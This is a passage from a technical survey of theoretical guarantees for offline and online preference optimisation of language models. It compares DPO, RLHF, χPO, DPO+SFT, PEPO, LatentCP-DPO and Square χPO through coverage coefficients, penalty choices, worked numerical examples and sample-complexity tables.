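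Probability ratios also don't account for what training can infer about one response from another. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a coefficient, D², that does. For a given response, D² is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of the pair's squared disagreement on that response to their average squared disagreement on the data. If the candidates include every possible reward function, D² for a response is one over its probability in the data, so the example above gives 10, 2.5 and 2. The all-policy version is the largest of these, 10, and the single-policy version is their average over responses from π⋆, 5.4.

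With a more restricted class, D² can be small even where the probability ratio is infinite. Song and colleagues consider three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and rewards that are weighted sums of the features. The reward gap between the first and third responses is then always twice the gap between the first and second. The third response never appears in the data, but comparisons of the first two still determine its reward, with only twice the error.

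They also simulated a larger version, with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, although that response was not among the 50 compared. In a second simulation without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though the data had no information about their quality.

### A small error on the data and a bad policy

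To show that coverage is necessary, Song and colleagues construct a policy that is accurate on the data but has an infinitely bad regularised objective. In their example, π_ref gives responses y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives a third response, y₃. They take the ideal regularised policy, multiply its probabilities for y₁ and y₂ by e^(−s/β), and assign the freed probability to y₃. This makes the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ too low by exactly s, so the root error on the data is s.

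With s = 0.047 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.625, and y₃ receives 37.5% of the probability. The KL penalty then contains the logarithm of 0.375/0, so the regularised objective is minus infinity. The same happens for any positive s.

The example is even worse for an algorithm that sees only comparisons. Both implicit rewards are off by the same amount, so their difference is exactly right, ε_stat is zero, and the policy has the same DPO loss as the ideal one. This holds for any probability of y₃ below 1, so Song and colleagues made their task harder than necessary by requiring accurate individual rewards.

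Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO could output such a policy. They are right that the proposition doesn't settle this, because it proves only that a bad policy can satisfy the error condition, not that training would find it. In fact, a network that starts from π_ref and makes finite changes to its scores cannot raise a probability that is exactly zero.

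Still, because the losses are tied, nothing in the DPO objective excludes the bad policy. For IPO, Song and colleagues do assume that training exactly minimises the average loss, and they still find minimisers that put probability on y₃. (Gopalan and colleagues trace DPO's failures mainly to policy classes that cannot express the true reward, a problem that remains even when π_ref is uniform.)

The failure also doesn't require a probability of exactly zero. Suppose π_ref generates y₃ with probability one in a million, y₁ and y₂ have reward 1, y₃ has reward 0, and β = 0.1. Let π̂ generate y₃ 37.5% of the time, as before, and split the remaining probability equally between y₁ and y₂.

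- The implicit reward of y₃ exceeds that of the other two by 1.33, so this policy is allowed under the earlier assumption that V_max = 2.
- Its reward differences involving y₃ are wrong by 2.33, but only about two pairs in a million include y₃, so ε_stat is 0.0033.
- Its regularised suboptimality is 0.83, of which 0.38 is lost reward and 0.45 is the penalty for departing from π_ref.

The root error is about 14 times smaller than the 0.047 used above, but the policy is far worse than π_ref. This is consistent with the theorem because the maximum ratio of π̂ is 375,000. A dataset of a million comparisons would contain y₃ only about twice, so it would provide very little evidence against the policy.

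### Two-stage RLHF and the KL ball

Song and colleagues prove a better guarantee for RLHF with a separate reward model. They assume that the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, and that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest regularised objective under that reward. This policy scores at least as well as π_ref does. Its gain in learned reward is at most 2R′, and the penalty cannot exceed the gain, so

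KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The ideal regularised policy also stays within a bounded KL divergence from π_ref, because the true reward is bounded too. The change of distribution therefore needs to cover only policies within that bound, so the KL-ball coefficient replaces C_glo. The rest of the proof is the same as for DPO. Since the ball contains only some of the policies, the new bound is never worse than the DPO bound.

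How much the KL-ball coefficient improves on the global one depends on β. With β = 0.1 and learned rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, the ball has radius 10. In the example with responses a, b and c, any radius above log 10 = 2.3 admits every policy, so the coefficient is 10, the same as the global one. A ball of radius 10 excludes policies that concentrate on responses much rarer than e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, but not policies that give such responses occasionally. Song and colleagues note that if a policy gives a response with probability p, a KL divergence of κ allows a ratio as large as e^(κ/p), so they have to assume that the KL-ball coefficient is reasonably small.

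Bounded rewards also limit the ratio directly. According to a lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, if the learned rewards span a range of 1, the resulting policy is at most e^(1/β) times as likely as π_ref to give any response. At β = 0.1 this is again 22,000. By the same reasoning, if V_max bounds every implicit reward difference in DPO, the ratio is at most e^(V_max/β), which is 485 million for V_max = 2 and β = 0.1.

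The two methods therefore differ in whether the reward is naturally bounded. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, but Song and colleagues see no comparable reason for DPO's implicit reward, a log-probability ratio, to stay bounded. They acknowledge that RLHF would also lose its guarantee if the learned reward were unbounded. They also show that DPO regains the KL-ball guarantee if training restricts it to policies within the ball. Their algorithm HyPO approximates this restriction by adding a KL penalty estimated on responses sampled from the current policy.

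Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of the ideal policy alone is not enough for ordinary RLHF, because a KL penalty is too weak to keep the policy away from responses with overestimated rewards.

### When the shortfall falls like 1/n

The bound C · ε_stat shrinks at the rate 1/√n because ε_stat does. The Cauchy-Schwarz step often makes this rate too pessimistic for the regularised objective.

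Before taking the root mean square, the bound was the average error on responses from π⋆ minus the average error on responses from π̂. When π⋆ is the ideal policy π_β and the errors are small, the two policies are nearly the same, so most of the error cancels. The remainder is proportional to the error times the change it causes in the policy. An error of e in the implicit reward changes log-probabilities by about e/β, so the shortfall is of order e²/β. Taking the root mean square discards this cancellation.

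For a precise version, recall that the regularised suboptimality relative to π_β is exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β). Let e(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − r(x, a). Fix a prompt, and consider a path of policies from π_β to π̂:

π_γ ∝ π_β · exp(γe/β), for γ from 0 to 1.

Let Λ(γ) be the logarithm of the average of exp(γe/β) over responses from π_β. Its first derivative is the mean of e/β under π_γ, and its second derivative is the variance. Writing out the KL divergence and integrating by parts gives

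KL(π̂ ‖ π_β) = Λ′(1) − Λ(1) = (1/β²) · ∫₀¹ γ · Var_γ(e) dγ,

where Var_γ(e) is the variance of e over responses from π_γ. A variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws, and the difference between two values of e is the error in a reward difference. If C bounds the ratio of every π_γ to π_ref, each variance is at most C² ε_stat²/2. The integral of γ contributes another factor of one half, and multiplying by β gives

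J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ C² · ε_stat² / (4β).

The right-hand side contains ε_stat² without a square root, so for fixed β and C it falls like 1/n. Zhao, Ji and colleagues use a lemma of the same form, with the squared error of single responses and a factor of 1/β.

An example with two responses shows the difference. Suppose their rewards are 1 and 0, π_ref assigns each probability 1/2, and β = 1. If the fitted reward difference is 1.1 instead of 1, the policy gives the better response 75.0% of the time, compared with the ideal 73.1%. The regularised suboptimality is only 0.00095, although the root mean square in the Cauchy-Schwarz step is 0.062. Halving the error in the reward difference to 0.05 halves that root mean square but reduces the suboptimality to about a quarter, 0.00024.

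### Why the fast rate gives little when β is small

The next table compares the two bounds at C = 4. The middle columns use ε_stat = 0.047, and the last two use 0.0047, the value with 100 times as much data.

| β | C · ε_stat | C² ε_stat²/(4β) | C · ε_stat, 100 times the data | C² ε_stat²/(4β), 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.00009 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.0009 |
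| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

The bounds are equal when β = C · ε_stat/4, which is 0.047 with the smaller dataset. Below that value the squared bound is worse, and it grows without limit as β approaches zero. More data lowers the crossing point, but for any given dataset the fast rate does not help when β is below it.

The table makes small values of β look better than they should, because it holds C at 4, when C would usually grow as β shrinks. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the ideal policy moves further from π_ref, and its ratio to π_ref can grow as fast as e^(R_max/β).

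The advantage also disappears when the aim is plain reward. Converting the squared bound into one on plain suboptimality adds the KL term for π⋆, which makes the total

C² ε_stat²/(4β) + β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref).

Increasing β shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. For fixed C, the best choice of β gives a bound of C · ε_stat · √KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref), which again decreases only as 1/√n.

### Which policies the data must cover for the fast rate

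The squared bound requires the data to cover every policy on the path from π_β to π̂. These policies depend on the fitted reward, so a guarantee stated in advance again seems to need all-policy coverage. Zhao and colleagues assumed such coverage in 2024 when they proved the first bound of order 1/ε for this kind of problem. Later work has removed this assumption in two ways.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* relies on the bound of e^(1/β) on probability ratios, which holds for every policy on the path if every candidate reward lies between 0 and 1. No separate coverage assumption is then needed when π_ref generates the data. The theorem covers fitting a reward by maximum likelihood on Bradley-Terry comparisons and then taking the policy that is optimal for that reward. Minimising the DPO loss over the policies that correspond to the candidate rewards gives the same policy,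 so the guarantee also applies to DPO.

The theorem requires many comparisons when β is small, because the number needed contains a factor of e^(2/β). For 1,000 candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and a regularised suboptimality of 0.01, it requires about 120,000 comparisons at β = 1 and about 80 trillion at β = 0.1.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues remove the exponential factor through pessimism. Their algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward, so that with high probability no response is overvalued and the error e is zero or negative everywhere. Moving along the path from π_β to π̂ then shifts probability away from the most undervalued responses, so the mean squared error can only fall. The data therefore need to cover only π_β, where the mean squared error is largest. The paper proves the result for noisy ratings of single responses and extends it to comparisons in an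 appendix.

In their 2026 analysis of problems with S prompts and A responses to each, Ji and colleagues subtract an allowance of √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N) from the average rating of a response that appears N times in the data. With 1,000 prompt-response pairs and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.65 after 100 appearances and 0.065 after 10,000. Their upper and lower bounds both contain the product SAC, where C is the maximum ratio of the ideal policy, so in the worst case every algorithm depends on how well the data cover that policy.

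The rate changes at β ≈ √(SAC/n). For S = 100 prompts, A = 10 responses, C = 4 and n = 1,000,000 ratings, this threshold is 0.063, ignoring constants and logarithms. Suboptimality is of order 0.004/β when β is above the threshold and stays of order 0.063 when β is below it, however small β is.

Hao and colleagues find the same trade-off when an agent makes H decisions in a row and receives rewards along the way. Their version of Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its estimate of each action's long-term value one observation at a time, reaches the 1/ε rate without pessimism, but with an extra factor of e^(H(H+1)/β). Adding pessimism removes this factor, which at β = 1 is about 400 for two decisions and 10^47 for ten.

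The next table gives the number of samples needed to reach a regularised suboptimality of ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in ε and δ. L is the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, D² is the all-policy coefficient based on disagreement, and D_⋆² is its version for the ideal policy.

| Analysis | Feedback | Pessimism | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, adapted to fixed data | Ratings | No | D² L/(βε) |
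| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Comparisons | No | e^(2/β) L/(βε) |
| Zhao, Ji and colleagues | Ratings | Yes | D_⋆² L/(βε) |
| Ji and colleagues, strong penalty | Ratings | Yes | SAC/(βε) |
| Ji and colleagues, weak penalty | Ratings | Yes | SAC/ε² |
| Hao and colleagues | Ratings at each of H steps | Yes | H⁷ SAC/(βε) |

Reversing the KL penalty changes the proof but not the rate. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) replaces KL(π ‖ π_ref) with KL(π_ref ‖ π). The argument that the squared error falls along the path fails for this penalty, but a different proof, which also uses pessimism, gives the 1/ε rate and requires the data to cover only the ideal policy.

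A stronger penalty can remove the coverage coefficient from the bound. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove this for a family of divergences that includes χ², which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. The ideal policy and the trained policy then both stay close to π_ref. In their simulations with two responses, suboptimality fell roughly like 1/n under both penalties, but poorer coverage raised it only under KL, consistent with the theory. Because the χ² penalty is part of the objective here, it also changes the target policy.

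Most of these algorithms work with explicit reward estimates, and an allowance for uncertainty is hard to compute with a large neural network. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds pessimism into a DPO-style loss. It trains a first policy on part of the labelled comparisons and uses the rest to calibrate a set of plausible reward differences for each pair of responses. The final policy maximises the expected log-likelihood of the preferences under the worst case in each set, using new prompts and responses that need no labels.

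The bound on regularised suboptimality has separate terms for the limits of the policy class, the width of the uncertainty sets and the estimation error. The estimation term falls as one over the number of unlabelled examples. A matching lower bound shows that this dependence is tight for the method in the worst case. It also shows that if the calibration sample and the confidence levels stay fixed, the uncertainty sets can bias the policy by an amount that no quantity of unlabelled data removes.

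## Changing the loss so that less coverage is needed

DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might return. A better guarantee would ensure that the trained policy performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover, even if the policy class also contains policies that favour responses missing from the data. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, which also works from a fixed dataset, treat this as the standard.

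The usual way to reduce the coverage needed is pessimism, which means assigning a low value to a response when the data contain little evidence about it. If two responses have nearly the same estimated reward and one of them is rare in the data, a pessimistic learner prefers the common one. DPO and ordinary RLHF treat both estimates as equally reliable. The explicit allowances for uncertainty in the previous section are impractical for large language models, so Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the DPO loss instead.

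### Why a KL penalty is too weak

KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages the logarithm of the ratio z = π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x), which grows slowly as z increases. In the previous section's example, the policy that favours the one-in-a-million response y₃ has a ratio of 375,000 on that response, but the logarithm is only 12.8. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.45, which offsets only about half of the 0.87 overestimate of the policy's reward relative to π_ref.

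The χ² divergence uses the ratio itself:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[ (z − 1)² ] = (C_π − 1)/2.

Here E_ref averages over responses from π_ref, and C_π, the average coverage coefficient from the previous section, is the average of z over responses from π. For the policy that favours y₃, C_π is about 140,000, and the penalty at β = 0.1 is about 7,000.

### Deriving χPO

χPO starts from an objective with both penalties:

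E[ r(x, a) ] − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Fix a prompt and set the derivative with respect to π(a | x) to zero. The χ² term contributes z − 1 and the KL term contributes log z + 1, so the ideal policy satisfies

r(x, a) = β( z + log z ) + λ(x),

where λ(x) is the shift that makes the probabilities sum to one. The corresponding formula for DPO has log z in place of z + log z. The shift again cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so χPO keeps DPO's logistic loss and changes only the implicit reward, from β log z to β(z + log z). It also clips the reward differences, as described earlier.

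The KL term remains because, under the χ² penalty alone, the ideal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. The KL term keeps every probability positive because log z falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero. Huang and colleagues show that its weight can be arbitrarily small, but not zero, with almost no effect on the guarantee.

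The formula also limits how far the ideal policy can move from π_ref. At least one response has a ratio z of at most 1, so z + log z is at most 1 for that response. Rewards differ by at most R_max, so z + log z is at most 1 + R_max/β for every other response, which means z is also at most 1 + R_max/β. For DPO the limit was e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for DPO.

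The new implicit reward also distinguishes between π₁ and π₂, the two policies from the opening section that had the same DPO loss. The ratios for the preferred and rejected responses were 2 and 0.5 under π₁, and 0.8 and 0.2 under π₂. χPO's implicit reward difference is therefore 0.289 for π₁ and 0.199 for π₂, so π₁ has the lower loss on that comparison.

### Proving the guarantee

The proof first bounds the reward error on responses from an arbitrary policy π. Draw a from π and b from π_ref. Reweighting a by its ratio and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

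E[ | Δ_π̂(x, a, b) − Δ⋆(x, a, b) | ] ≤ √C_π · ε_stat = √( 1 + 2 D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) ) · ε_stat.

The χ² divergence therefore measures how much the error can grow when responses come from π instead of π_ref. (In this section ε_stat refers to reward differences before clipping, which adds a factor of at most 2V_max/R_max to the clipped error.)

Next, the trained policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, r̂ = β(ẑ + log ẑ), where ẑ is the ratio of π̂ to π_ref. The objective is concave in π, and π̂ satisfies the derivative condition above with λ = 0. No comparison policy π⋆ can therefore score higher than π̂ on this objective. Comparing the two scores, and measuring each reward relative to π_ref, gives

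J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ [ √C_⋆ · ε_stat + β D_χ²(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) ] + [ √C_π̂ · ε_stat − β D_χ²(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ].

Every term in the bracket for π⋆ is small if the data cover π⋆. In the bracket for π̂, the error grows like √C_π̂, while the penalty grows linearly in C_π̂. With s = √C_π̂, this bracket equals s·ε_stat − β(s² − 1)/2, which is at most ε_stat²/(2β) + β/2, whatever the coverage of π̂.

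This cancellation fails for DPO. The KL penalty is at most β log C_π̂, which grows more slowly than √C_π̂, so it cannot offset the error when coverage is poor.

KL divergence is at most log C_⋆, which is at most C_⋆ − 1. Substituting this into the bracket for π⋆ gives the final bound:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ √C_⋆ · ε_stat + (3/2) β C_⋆ + ε_stat²/(2β).

(The published proof has βC_⋆ in the middle because it assumes that KL divergence never exceeds D_χ². That can fail. If a policy drops a response that π_ref gives 10% of the time and keeps the others in proportion, its KL divergence is 0.105 and its D_χ² is 0.056. Only the constant changes.)

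Huang and colleagues call the middle term bias, because a strong penalty holds the policy back even when the fitted reward is right. They call the last term overoptimisation error, because a weak penalty lets the policy exploit mistakes in the fitted reward. The table shows how these two terms trade off with ε_stat = 0.047 and C_⋆ = 2.08, the values used in earlier examples.

| β | Estimation | Bias | Overoptimisation | Total |
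|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.033 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

Setting β = ε_stat/√C_⋆, which is 0.033 here, makes the total 3√C_⋆ · ε_stat. Substituting the earlier bound on ε_stat gives the χPO theorem quoted at the start, with its 1/√n rate for plain reward.

The same argument shows that χPO cannot do much worse than the reference policy. If π⋆ is π_ref, the bracket for π⋆ is zero, because the average reward difference between two independent responses from the same policy is zero. The remaining terms, ε_stat²/(2β) + β/2, total 0.05 at β = 0.033.

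Choosing β is harder in practice than in the proof because the best value depends on C_⋆, which varies with the comparison policy. A developer who doesn't know C_⋆ can set β in proportion to the error bound, but the guarantee then grows like C_⋆ instead of √C_⋆. For a policy class derived from bounded rewards, Huang and colleagues prove that some β achieves the √C_⋆ bound for all comparison policies at once, but they know of no way to find it from data. The realizability assumption also depends on β, because the class has to contain the ideal policy for the chosen β.

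The assumption that implicit reward differences stay below V_max already keeps every ratio in the class below 1 + V_max/β, which is a form of all-policy coverage. The cancellation still gives a stronger bound than this limit alone. Using the limit directly in place of the cancellation leaves an error of about √(V_max/β) · ε_stat, and the bound then falls only as n^(−1/3), even with the best β.

Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that depends on R_max instead of V_max, for a method that fits a separate reward model and then maximises its reward minus a χ² penalty. This method needs a reinforcement learning stage and a second set of prompts, which need no labels. It also has to cap the penalty for very large ratios, because otherwise a few rare responses could dominate the estimate of the penalty.

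### A four-response example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt, four responses and two candidate reward functions. The numbers below are for n = 10 comparisons.

| Response | π_ref | True reward, r₁ | Other candidate, r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The candidates differ only on a₁ and a₂. Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, so the chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears is 0.9^20, or 12%. In that case r₁ and r₂ fit the data equally well, and training may return r₂.

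No algorithm could then identify a₁ as the best response. A more reasonable comparison policy always gives a₀, which has a reward of 0.5 and a coverage coefficient of 2.

DPO and χPO fit the same wrong reward but turn it into different policies. DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(r₂/β) and normalises. At β = 0.1 the weights are 0.5 × e^5 = 74 for a₀ and 0.05 × e^10 = 1,101 for a₂, so a₂ receives 94% of the probability. χPO solves z + log z = (r₂ − λ)/β, where z is the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability and λ = 0.318 makes the new probabilities sum to one. The ratios are 1.45 for a₀, 5.17 for a₂ and 0.04 for the other two, so a₂ receives 26%.

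The shortfall in the next table is relative to always giving a₀, under the true reward.

| β | DPO: a₀ | DPO: a₂ | DPO: shortfall | χPO: a₀ | χPO: a₂ | χPO: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 0.17 | 59% | 9% | 0.17 |
| 0.217 | 48% | 48% | 0.26 | 69% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.47 | 72% | 26% | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.50 | 55% | 45% | 0.23 |

The reference policy's shortfall is 0.20, so DPO makes the model worse in the last three rows. At β = 0.1 it lowers the probability of both responses in the data, a₀ and a₃, and shifts that probability to a response that is not in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this with the common observation that preferred and rejected responses both become less likely during DPO training. χPO is less sensitive to β, but at β = 0.05 it also does worse than π_ref.

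With only ten comparisons and a well-chosen β, DPO has a shortfall of about 0.16, close to χPO's 0.13. For general n, π_ref assigns probability 1/(2n) to each of a₁ and a₂. DPO then fails at every β up to 1/(2 log n), with a shortfall of about 0.25 or more, because a₂ has at least as much weight as a₀. However, raising β to 1/log n, twice that limit, reduces the shortfall to about 1/√n, so the four-response example does not by itself show that tuning β is insufficient.

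To rule out a larger β, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt that needs a smaller one. On this prompt, a₀ has a reward of ζ = log 2/(2 log n), and the other responses have a reward of zero. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), then e^(ζ/β) is at most 2, and DPO gives a₀ at most two-thirds of the time. Its average shortfall over the two prompts is then at least ζ/6, or about 0.058/log n. If β is smaller, DPO fails on the original prompt.

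No single β works for both prompts, so DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Over a range of β values at n = 1,000,000, again with the wrong fitted reward, the lowest shortfall is about 0.0057 for DPO and 0.00003 for χPO. The second prompt's reward changes with n, so this is a worst-case comparison and doesn't show how the shortfall shrinks on one fixed problem as n grows.

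### Adding a supervised term

Several groups proposed a different change in 2024. DPO+SFT adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the probability of reference responses high:

L(π) − w · β · E_ref[ log π(a | x) ], with a weight w > 0.

The term comes from a pessimistic max-min problem in which the learner looks for the policy with the best regularised objective, measured relative to π_ref, under the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons well. Its guarantee depends only on coverage of the comparison policy, even for general reward classes, but the problem is difficult to solve for a language model.

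If the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, swapping the order in which the learner and the opponent choose does not change the value. The learner's best response to a reward r is then the ideal policy π_r, and its advantage over π_ref in the regularised objective is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). Minimising this quantity together with the DPO loss gives the formula above, because the two objectives differ only by a constant.

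Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features form a convex class, but the functions that a neural network can represent generally do not. Huang and colleagues use the same two prompts to show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. Since π_ref gives a₁ and a₂ equally often, the supervised term has the same value for the policies derived from r₁ and r₂. It therefore cannot break the tie between them, and DPO+SFT may return the same bad policy as DPO for any w and β.

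Adding the averages of r₁ and r₂ to the class would remove the failure in this example. On the four-response prompt with n = 10 and β = 0.1, β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.41 for both original policies and 0.15 for the policy derived from the midpoint of the two rewards. The midpoint fits the data as well as r₁ and r₂ do, so DPO+SFT would select its policy over the original two. The midpoint policy gives a₁ and a₂ equally often, and its shortfall is only 0.002. No one has proved whether a condition weaker than convexity, one that neural networks satisfy, would be enough.

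### An ensemble for data of unknown origin

The guarantees for χPO assume that π_ref generated the compared responses, and those for DPO+SFT assume access to a policy whose responses the data cover well. Neither assumption is safe for a mixed dataset such as UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) for this situation.

PEPO splits the comparisons into L equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. The loss shifts each implicit reward difference by an amount that depends on how often the pair appears, so that a smaller difference fits a given win rate. The shift is 0.69 for a response that won 8 of 10 comparisons and 0.10 for one that won 80 of 100.

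After a correction puts the members' implicit rewards on the same scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value any member assigns to it. A response that one member overvalues by chance therefore gains little unless all the others overvalue it too.

The normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses, so a developer cannot compute the final probabilities. Rejection sampling avoids this problem by drawing a response from a member or another suitable proposal policy, then accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest corrected value divided by the proposal policy's probability of that response. When the members disagree more, the system rejects more responses and generation is slower.

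Barla and colleagues prove that if L is at least 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ), where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, the ensemble's estimates are pessimistic with high probability. For 1,000 prompts, 10 responses and δ = 0.05, L has to be 51. A larger ensemble than necessary is harmful, because each member then has fewer comparisons to learn from. The number of comparisons needed for a regularised suboptimality of ε is, up to logarithms and powers of R_max,

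C_⋆ · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ)/ε².

C_⋆ is the average ratio of the comparison policy to the unknown data distribution. The developer doesn't need to know C_⋆ or that distribution, and the bound holds for any β. Another version of the bound, with a 1/ε rate, uses the maximum ratio instead of the average.

The drawback is the factor |X||A|² in the bound. This factor is 10,000 with 100 prompts and 10 responses, and if every possible 200-token answer counts as a separate response, the bound is too large to be useful. In the same setting, the factor for χPO is |X||A|, and its bound extends to general policy classes. Barla and colleagues describe a guarantee for general classes with an unknown data distribution as the main open question.

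The PEPO experiments on UltraFeedback apply the minimum to each token instead of to whole responses, which is faster but not covered by the theorem. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate against the initial model was 76% for PEPO, 71% for χPO and 70% for DPO+SFT, each at its best epoch. Two or three members were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires. PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

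### Conformal uncertainty sets

LatentCP-DPO, introduced in the previous section, builds its sets of plausible reward differences with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples (the calibration set) to decide which outcomes are plausible for a new case. Liu and colleagues record how improbable the true labels in the calibration set are under the first policy. They use these scores to set a threshold that the true label for a new pair of responses should meet with probability at least 1 − γ. The plausible labels for that pair are those that meet the threshold.

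The next step converts the plausible labels into a set of plausible reward differences. If only one label is plausible, the set contains every reward difference that gives this label a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the permitted chance that the set misses the true difference. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this probability is at least 90%, so the reward difference in favor of the plausible winner is at least log 9 ≈ 2.2. If both labels are plausible, or neither is, the set contains every reward difference.

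If we train against the worst reward difference in each set, the best prediction for each pair, taken separately, is exactly 90% for the winner when only one label is plausible and 50% otherwise. These predictions correspond to fitted reward differences of 2.2 in either direction, or 0. If the true difference is 1, all of them are wrong, which explains why the method's bias can persist however many unlabelled pairs there are.

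The three error terms in the upper bound share a factor of C_comp/(2β), up to a constant:

- Policy approximation error is the smallest mean squared error in reward differences that any policy in the class can achieve. It replaces the realizability assumption.
- Conformal uncertainty depends on γ/α, on how often the set of plausible labels fails to single out a winner, and on the size of the calibration set.
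- Statistical estimation error is (d + log(2/δ))/n_opt, where d measures the complexity of the class and n_opt is the number of unlabelled pairs.

The method does not need the probabilities of the data-generating policy, but it requires the Bradley-Terry model to be correct and the calibration and training pairs to come from the same distribution as future pairs.

Despite its pessimism, LatentCP-DPO does not have a single-policy guarantee. The coefficient C_comp is a ratio of squared reward errors, with the error on responses from a policy and the ideal policy in the numerator and the error on the data in the denominator. It is maximized over every policy in the class, so one poorly covered policy can make it very large. The theorem separates the sources of error more finely than the one for χPO, but it does not show that conformal sets reduce the coverage that DPO needs.

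### Private and corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, keep χPO's implicit reward and replace the logistic loss, to handle labels that someone has altered. One reason to alter labels is privacy. In randomised response, each label is flipped with a known probability q before the developer sees it, so that no single label reveals an annotator's opinion with confidence. Writing the recorded label as y = 1 or −1, the new loss is

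[ 2σ(Δ_π) − 1 − c·y ]², where c = 1/(1 − 2q).

Flipping shrinks the average label by a factor of 1 − 2q, and multiplying by c restores it. Robust DPO uses the same factor, but its loss can be negative, while the squared loss here cannot. This squared loss applies to the predicted probability, unlike IPO's, so the best prediction is still the Bradley-Terry probability and realizability still holds.

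The guarantee has the same form as χPO's, with the error multiplied by c. At a standard privacy parameter of 1, q is 27% and c is 2.2, so the method needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons. Zhou and colleagues note that the error bound for robust DPO falls only as n^(−1/4), even for linear models, and requires all-policy coverage.

They also allow a fraction α of the labels to come from an arbitrary unknown source. Up to a constant, the shortfall is then at most

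e^(2R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √C_⋆ · ( c · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α ).

The term √α does not shrink with more data. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2 and C_⋆ = 2.08, √α is multiplied by 21, so corrupting 1% of the labels adds 2.1 to the bound, which is more than the largest shortfall any policy could have. The bound is informative only when the corrupted fraction is below about 0.2%. Zhou and colleagues believe that a better analysis could replace √α with α, which would reduce the 2.1 to 0.21, but they have not proved it.

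If the corruption happens after the privacy step rather than before it, √α becomes √(cα). Corrupted labels then do more damage because the loss multiplies them by c as well. This comparison is between two upper bounds, so it does not prove that the order matters, although a similar separation is known for the simpler problem of mean estimation.

A stronger form of privacy protects the prompts and responses too, and limits how much any one comparison can influence the trained policy. To achieve it, Zhou and colleagues draw a policy at random from the class, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the squared loss rises. This limits the influence of each comparison because changing one changes the total loss by at most 4. Drawing from such a distribution over neural networks is computationally infeasible, so the result shows how many comparisons are enough but doesn't provide a practical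 algorithm.

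## Adding up squared errors over training rounds and over tokens

The guarantees in the previous two sections assume a fixed dataset, so they depend on how well the responses in it cover the good ones. A developer who can obtain new labels during training can instead train in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates responses, an annotator compares them, and the developer refits the policy to the comparisons. Online DPO, the simplest version, draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy and refits with the ordinary DPO loss.

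With fixed data, a proof has to bound the error of one trained policy. Training over T rounds produces T policies. Each one is trained on comparisons of responses from earlier policies, and then generates responses on which its implicit reward may be badly wrong. The proof has to show that the sum of these errors grows more slowly than T.

### XPO and optimism

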